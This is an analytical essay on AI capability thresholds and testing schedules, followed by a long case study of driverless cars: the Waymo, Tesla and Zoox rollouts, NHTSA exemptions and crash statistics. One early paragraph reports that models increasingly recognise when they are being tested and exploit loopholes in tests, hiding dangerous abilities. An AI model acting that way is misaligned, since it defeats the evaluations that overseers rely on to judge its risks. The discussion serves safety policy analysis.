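Suppose models become dangerous at 180 points on a scale like the ECI, and a company tests its models every quarter and adds protections once one scores 175. At 14 points a year, models gain 3.5 points between tests. A model just below 175 at one test reaches about 178.5 by the next, so the company can still act in time. But if the same quarter also brings a jump of 4.7 points, the estimated size of the jump from reasoning models, the model reaches about 183.2 and the company discovers the danger too late.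 To allow for such a jump, the company would have to lower its threshold to 171.8. If no jump came, its protections would then begin about seven months before they were needed, instead of about four.

An extra three months of precaution seems a reasonable burden. The margin would have to be wider for particular skills, which can jump further than general ability. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software flaws, for example, jumped by seven months. To catch a jump of that size, a company that tests quarterly would need a margin of ten months, or longer if the protections took time to build.

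A late warning does much less damage if the company has to test every model before release, because it can keep even a model whose abilities have jumped in the laboratory until the protections are ready. A threshold can therefore work in time during a jump if crossing it automatically blocks the release. If crossing it only starts a consultation or a new bill, the response will come too late. Testing before release doesn't protect against earlier dangers, such as the theft of an unreleased model or its misuse by the company's own staff.

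All of this assumes that tests measure ability correctly, which is getting harder to ensure. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could escape notice. Scoring each step of a long task would give an earlier warning than counting only complete successes. Users may also discover abilities after release by giving the model better tools than the evaluators did.

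Companies can deal with some of this uncertainty by adding safeguards unless tests show that a model doesn't need them. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May, although it had not established that the model had crossed its capability threshold. This policy lets companies add protection without waiting for clearer results, but some harmless models will carry safeguards they don't need.

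The weakest point of voluntary thresholds is that the same company sets the threshold, runs the test and loses money if the model fails. Outside evaluators would remove that conflict of interest, but governments need staff who can judge their work. Leicht recommends building this expertise because it is useful whether progress is smooth, stalls or jumps. Many governments are far from having it. A week before the nudification ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework to enforce it, and a fake nude image is far easier to recognise than a model's ability to help build a weapon.

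## Driverless cars, where all three had to advance

Waymo launched the first driverless taxi service open to anyone thirteen years after robot cars first finished a course in mock city traffic. Waymo began as a project at Google and, like Google, is owned by Alphabet.

| Period | Technology | Production | Regulation | What held up wider use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2008 | Vehicles finish closed courses | Single research vehicles | Hardly tested | Technology |
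| 2009–2019 | Cars drive on public roads, nearly always with a safety driver | Small fleets of converted cars | Several states allow trials, and Arizona allows cars with nobody inside | Technology |
| 2020–2024 | Waymo carries the public without a driver | Hundreds of converted cars | California issues permits in stages | Technology, and permits in California |
| 2025–2026 | Waymo passes 271 million driverless miles | Waymo has about 4,000 cars, and Tesla starts building its own design | The first American exemption for a taxi without controls | Depends on the company |

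By 2026 Waymo needed more cars. Zoox, which Amazon owns, had waited four years for permission to charge passengers. Tesla had cars and passengers but had published little evidence of how safely its cars drove.

### From closed courses to city streets

DARPA, a research agency of the US military, held its first race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. The best entry covered just over seven miles of the roughly 140-mile course. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours. The record distance grew about eighteenfold in nineteen months, partly because a vehicle that can handle one rocky stretch can usually handle the next.

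In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a disused air force base in California, where the vehicles had to obey traffic law among other moving cars. Six of the eleven finalists finished the course of about 60 miles, and Carnegie Mellon University's car won. Two of the six collided with each other at low speed.

Dependable driving was still far off. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the streets where it operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles, which is more than 4,000 times the length of the 2007 course. If developers had started at one dangerous mistake every 60 miles and doubled the distance every year, they would have needed about 12 years to match human drivers. After seven years, their cars would still have made a dangerous mistake about every 8,000 miles and needed somebody at the wheel. Steady progress could therefore have produced more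 than a decade of impressive demonstrations without a driverless service.

Many forecasters missed this. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to have access to driverless cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. In 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted a million robotaxis on the road the next year. In April 2025 he told investors to expect millions of self-driving Teslas by the end of that year, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Tesla opened its service in Austin that June with a few cars and an employee in each one.

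Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public in October 2020, and use grew slowly at first. Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles with no driver in early 2023. The total passed 220 million by the end of March 2026 and reached 271.3 million by the end of June, doubling about every five months on average since the first million.

The most recent growth is much slower. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or 3.9 million a week. Waymo was already reporting more than 4 million a week when the total was 170 million. But the 271.3 million total covers only five areas, and *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) counts 15 American metropolitan areas with a Waymo service, so some of the growth may have moved to cities that the total leaves out.

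Tesla began later and relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. According to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), Tesla's first safety report for its robotaxi service covers 22 January to 18 October 2026. In that time its cars in Dallas drove 608,130 miles without a safety monitor, the highest total after Austin's. Waymo's whole fleet drives about that many miles in a day.

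### Building the cars

Waymo adds sensors and computers to ordinary cars that it buys, so it did not have to wait for a factory of its own. In 2018 it announced that it would buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, which it said could provide about a million trips a day. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Waymo had only 4,000 vehicles in total and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, with help from $5 billion of new debt. Waymo probably would not borrow that much to buy cars if it still doubted that they could drive themselves.

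Waymo also reportedly wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Meeting that target from late October required adding nearly 400 cars a week, while going from 8,000 to 20,000 during 2027 would take only about 230 a week. Production normally speeds up over time, so the 2026 target looks doubtful.

Newer vehicles need less equipment. Waymo's Jaguars carry 29 cameras and five lidars, while its next vehicle, the Ojai, has 13 cameras and four lidars. In mid-November, Waymo had 874 Jaguars and 447 Ojais registered in Texas.

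Tesla designed a new car, the Cybercab, with two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Musk showed a prototype in October 2024 and promised production before 2027 at a price below $30,000. This forecast held up much better than his earlier ones. Paid rides began in Austin on 3 September 2026, and in November Tesla opened invitation-only orders at $29,990, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). On 3 December Musk said that Tesla would sell a few Cybercabs that month. Tesla's staff still move stuck cars remotely, and the software that would let owners do this is unfinished.

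By 26 November, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, but riders had recorded only 518 of them on the road (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). The registrations cover all the cars Tesla has built for the state, including any that don't carry passengers. Riders will have missed some cars, so the number in service probably lies between the two figures.

Empty miles offset some of the savings from a cheaper car. Suppose a converted car costs $100,000, a purpose-built one costs $30,000, and each lasts 300,000 miles. The purchase price comes to 33 cents a mile for the converted car and 10 cents for the purpose-built one. If half the miles carry no passenger, the cost per passenger mile doubles to 67 and 20 cents. That share is realistic, since *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found in state data that nearly half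 of Waymo's miles in California are empty. Cutting the converted car's empty share to a quarter would lower its cost to 44 cents per passenger mile, which closes almost half the gap without new hardware.

Hubbard also reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, its record for the state. That is about 51,000 a day, a twentieth of the daily rides Waymo had said 20,000 Jaguars could provide.

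### Permission to leave out the brake pedal

An American carmaker can sell a new model without prior government approval. The carmaker certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards. The states decide who or what may drive on their roads. According to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, Tesla has concentrated on Texas and Florida because they have fewer restrictions. People still supervise its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area.

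Many federal standards assume a human driver. The brake standard requires a foot control, and others cover mirrors and windscreen wipers. Waymo's Jaguars kept all of these parts, so the standards did not hold Waymo back. A company that leaves these parts out can apply for an exemption, but the law limits each exemption to 2,500 vehicles a year.

In 2022 Zoox certified, without seeking an exemption, that its carriage-like taxi with no manual controls met federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an investigation. An inspection report in December 2024 listed several apparent breaches, according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025). In August 2025 NHTSA let Zoox run the vehicles as a demonstration, on condition that it stopped claiming they met every standard.

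Zoox's exemption for commercial use came on 31 July 2026 and lasts two years. NHTSA (2026) waived parts of eight standards because they would have kept Zoox's vehicle off the market despite it being at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. The agency can widen or update the permitted operations as the driving software matures. Zoox may now deploy up to 5,000 vehicles but had only 105 at the time, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). The exemption therefore shifted Zoox's obstacle from regulation to production almost immediately.

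Tesla certified the Cybercab itself, a route Zoox had abandoned, and did not apply for an exemption. Musk has talked of two million Cybercabs in the United States, which would take 800 years at the 2,500 a year that an exemption allows.

NHTSA opened inquiry AQ26002 on 3 September 2026, the day the Cybercab entered service. Its opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), estimates that the inquiry covers 1,000 vehicles, although Tesla had started with only a small number. NHTSA is examining what process and technical data Tesla relied on, and how far the certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable to a car without a driver.

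A week later, NHTSA sent 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) explains that NHTSA asked how a car without pedals meets the foot-control rule. The agency also asked whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car, which could break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. It replied, but marked the entire response confidential.

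NHTSA had not announced any finding of a violation by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). Tesla kept expanding and brought the Cybercab to Dallas in November. The dispute may lose its importance, because NHTSA is working on eight rule changes, including ones for brake pedals and mirrors. NHTSA says companies may no longer need individual exemptions once these changes are complete. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes Tesla as betting that its reading of the rules will survive or that the rules will change first.

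None of these decisions tests how well the software drives. When NHTSA granted the Zoox exemption, it noted that no federal performance requirements exist for a system that replaces the driver. The agency has begun developing the first ones with outside experts and expects the work to take about three years. Regulation has fallen behind the technology here, because federal law has detailed requirements for the brake pedal but leaves the regulation of driving to the states.

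### China and Germany

China and Germany both check more before a car reaches the road. In China, a carmaker needs the industry ministry's approval for a new model, and city governments decide where driverless cars may run. Shenzhen passed the first detailed local law in 2022. The law allows driverless cars in designated areas and makes the owner or operator liable for their accidents. Baidu, the largest Chinese operator, reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, roughly as many as Waymo had reported that spring.

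Germany passed a national law on driverless cars in 2021, before most countries did. The federal vehicle authority approves the car, and the state government approves the area where it will run. The operator must appoint a technical supervisor who can switch the car off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it has proposed. European Union rules from 2022 created a common approval for driverless vehicles but initially limited it to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

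R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* attributes much of China's success to a national policy that leaves room for local experiments. Germany had a national law too, yet in October 2026 Waymo was still only planning to enter the country. Clear permission may be necessary, but Germany lacked a company with Waymo's or Baidu's experience of running large driverless fleets. The article also states that more than 20% of cars sold in China will be driverless by 2030, but the record of such forecasts justifies much less confidence.

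### How many miles prove a car safe

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Their study, *Driving to Safety*, used the American death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a car causes deaths at a rate r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

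Driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. If they were just as deadly, their chance of driving n miles without a death would be e^(−rn), where r is the human death rate per mile. That chance falls to 5% when n = 3.0 ÷ r, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

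The rate has changed little. NHTSA estimated it at about 1.2 for 2024 and 1.1 for the first nine months of 2025, which put the required distance at 250 million and 272 million miles. Waymo reached 271 million in June 2026, so it appears to have just passed the test.

But the calculation assumes no deaths, and at least two people have died in crashes involving a Waymo car. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck him. Waymo's software does not appear to have caused either death, but the national rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so each one raises the distance required.

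| Deaths so far | Miles needed at 1.1 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |

This test would require about twice Waymo's June mileage. It is harsher than it looks, because the national rate divides one death in a two-car crash by the miles of both cars, while a count of every fatal crash involving a Waymo divides that death by Waymo's miles alone. However, the national rate also includes rural roads, which have more deaths per mile than the city streets where Waymo mostly drives.

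Measuring a death rate precisely takes far longer. To get within 20% of the true rate, researchers need about 96 deaths, which human drivers would cause in 8.8 billion miles. To get within 10%, they need four times as many deaths.

Injury crashes are much more common, so counting them gives an answer sooner. The table takes its human rates for the two kinds of injury crash from Waymo's data.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one for 95% confidence | Time at 4 million miles a week |
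|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.011 | 272 million | 16 months |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 3½ weeks |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1½ days |

Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's cars had roughly 180 crashes with any injury, compared with an expected 1,020 for human drivers. Chance could have made the count of three unusually low, but even the top of its 95% range, 8.8 crashes, is 85% below the human figure.

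Most of the obvious objections to the comparison do not change the result much. Waymo raised the human injury rate because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, Waymo's rate is still about 74% lower. Waymo also adjusted the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The estimated human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, but Waymo's average of 0.67 is well below both.

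Other limits of the comparison are harder to correct for. The human figures exclude freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. A crash counts as serious only once Waymo has the police report, so a few may be missing. Three more would double the count and lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and make up almost half of the remaining total. A driverless car can avoid running a red light more easily than it can avoid being hit by a distracted driver behind it.

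Injuries are still an imperfect guide to deaths, because a system could handle ordinary traffic very well and have one rare fault that kills. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the service a year later.

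Software updates complicate the count further, because miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one. If a company with Waymo's mileage released a new version every three months, each version would drive about 52 million miles, far too few for a test based on deaths. People would have about 11 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so a version with one or none would almost certainly be safer than human drivers.

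But it is much harder to tell whether the new version is worse than the last. At Waymo's recorded rate, its cars would average about 0.6 serious crashes over 52 million miles. A version twice as dangerous would average about 1.2, but would still have none about a third of the time. Developers therefore have to catch such faults beforehand with simulations and test tracks.

Waymo's crash reductions have held while the company changed its software and entered new cities. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Over 271.3 million miles, the reductions are 93% and 96%.

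Only Waymo has this record. If human drivers in Dallas have injury crashes as often as Waymo estimates for Austin, they would have about two over the 608,130 miles Tesla has driven there. A car no safer than a human driver would have none over that distance 14% of the time, so even a record with no injury crashes would not show with 95% confidence that Tesla's cars are safer. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA noted that Tesla had filed numerous crash reports several months late, and late reports can make a recent safety record look better than it is. NHTSA is also investigating whether the version of Tesla's software that drivers supervise detects poor visibility and warns them in time, according to *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The answer would matter for Tesla's taxis too if they depend on similar cameras.

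### Whether delay cost lives

More than 278,000 people died on American roads between 2018 and 2024. R Street Institute argues that Congress could have saved many of them by passing either the SELF DRIVE Act or the AV START Act in 2017. The bills would have set a federal framework for driverless cars and overridden some state rules. The House version would eventually have allowed each manufacturer 100,000 exempted vehicles a year. Unions, trial lawyers and safety groups opposed the bills, and one opponent warned that the public would become "crash test dummies".

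Another RAND study, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, supports allowing driverless cars early. It compared allowing them once they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In most of its scenarios the earlier start saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over decades, because the cars spread and improved sooner.

If driverless cars eventually did half of American driving and cut deaths by 80% on those miles, they would prevent about 15,000 deaths a year. A law that postponed all of this by one year would lead to about 15,000 more deaths in total, though very few of them would occur in the year of the delay. This is a much better argument than a count of the people who have already died.

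It is unclear whether the law caused the delay. Federal standards did not stop Waymo, because its cars had ordinary controls. Arizona allowed cars with nobody inside well before Waymo opened its service there to the public. Even so, Waymo did not reach one million driverless miles across all cities until early 2023. If permission had been the main obstacle, driverless cars should have spread quickly in Phoenix around 2018, but they did not.

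The supply of cars was another limit. Waymo's fleet drives about 208 million miles a year. American drivers would cause two or three deaths over that distance at the national rate, so even a perfect fleet of that size could prevent no more than that. To drive about 330 billion miles a year, a tenth of the American total, Waymo would need more than six million cars at its current mileage per car, and no law passed in 2017 could have put that many on the road by 2024.

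In 2017 it was correct to reply that the evidence was not yet there, because driverless cars had not covered enough miles without a safety driver to measure even their rate of injury crashes. In March 2018, while the Senate was considering its bill, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe as its safety driver looked at her phone. Congress also could not have applied the 10% rule from *The Enemy of Good*, because confirming a 10% difference in deaths takes tens of billions of miles.

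That reply has since become much weaker. In August 2026 Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that there was no evidence yet that driverless cars are safe. There is a great deal of evidence that Waymo's cars are safe when it comes to injuries on the city streets where they drive. Her objection still holds for deaths, and for companies that have published too little data. The R Street Institute makes the opposite mistake when it credits driverless cars in general with Waymo's results.

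Delay is therefore harder to justify now than it was in 2017, at least for Waymo, because a city that keeps Waymo's cars out in 2026 gives up a measured reduction in injuries. Letting every company in because of Waymo's record would carry a different risk. An unsafe system could injure people, and its owner could lose permission to operate, as Cruise did. If the public then turned against driverless cars in general, safer companies would be delayed too. States could reduce both risks by letting each company's fleet grow as its own injury data accumulate, much as NHTSA can now widen what Zoox's vehicles may do.

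### AI that needs no new hardware

For most of this history, software was a bigger obstacle than hardware. Waymo could buy ordinary cars, but it had to wait longest for software that could drive without a safety driver. An AI agent that handles payments or medical decisions unsupervised could face a similar wait, even though nobody has to build a machine for it. Waymo's experience supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the need for reliability slows the spread of AI in high-stakes work.

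The comparison with driverless cars is much weaker for AI whose work a person checks. Millions of drivers already used lane-keeping and automatic braking while driverless cars were still being tested, because the driver remained in charge. A chatbot that drafts letters is more like those features than like a driverless taxi.

Software can also collect evidence faster than driverless cars can. If an AI service does ten million tasks a day and one in a million goes badly wrong, it has ten serious failures a day. A fleet of Waymo's size needs months to gather useful evidence about deaths. But a wrong tax calculation, unlike a crash, may go unnoticed for years. Developers also replace AI models every few months, so a model may be replaced before anyone learns of its rare failures.

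Driverless cars took thirteen years to go from mock traffic to public service, but that is a poor guide to how long other AI will take. The teams of 2007 did not have the modern neural networks that now help cars recognise what is around them, and a car cannot safely learn by crashing. Once in public use, software may also spread faster than driverless cars did. Waymo's total mileage doubled about every five months, even though each additional car had to come from a factory.
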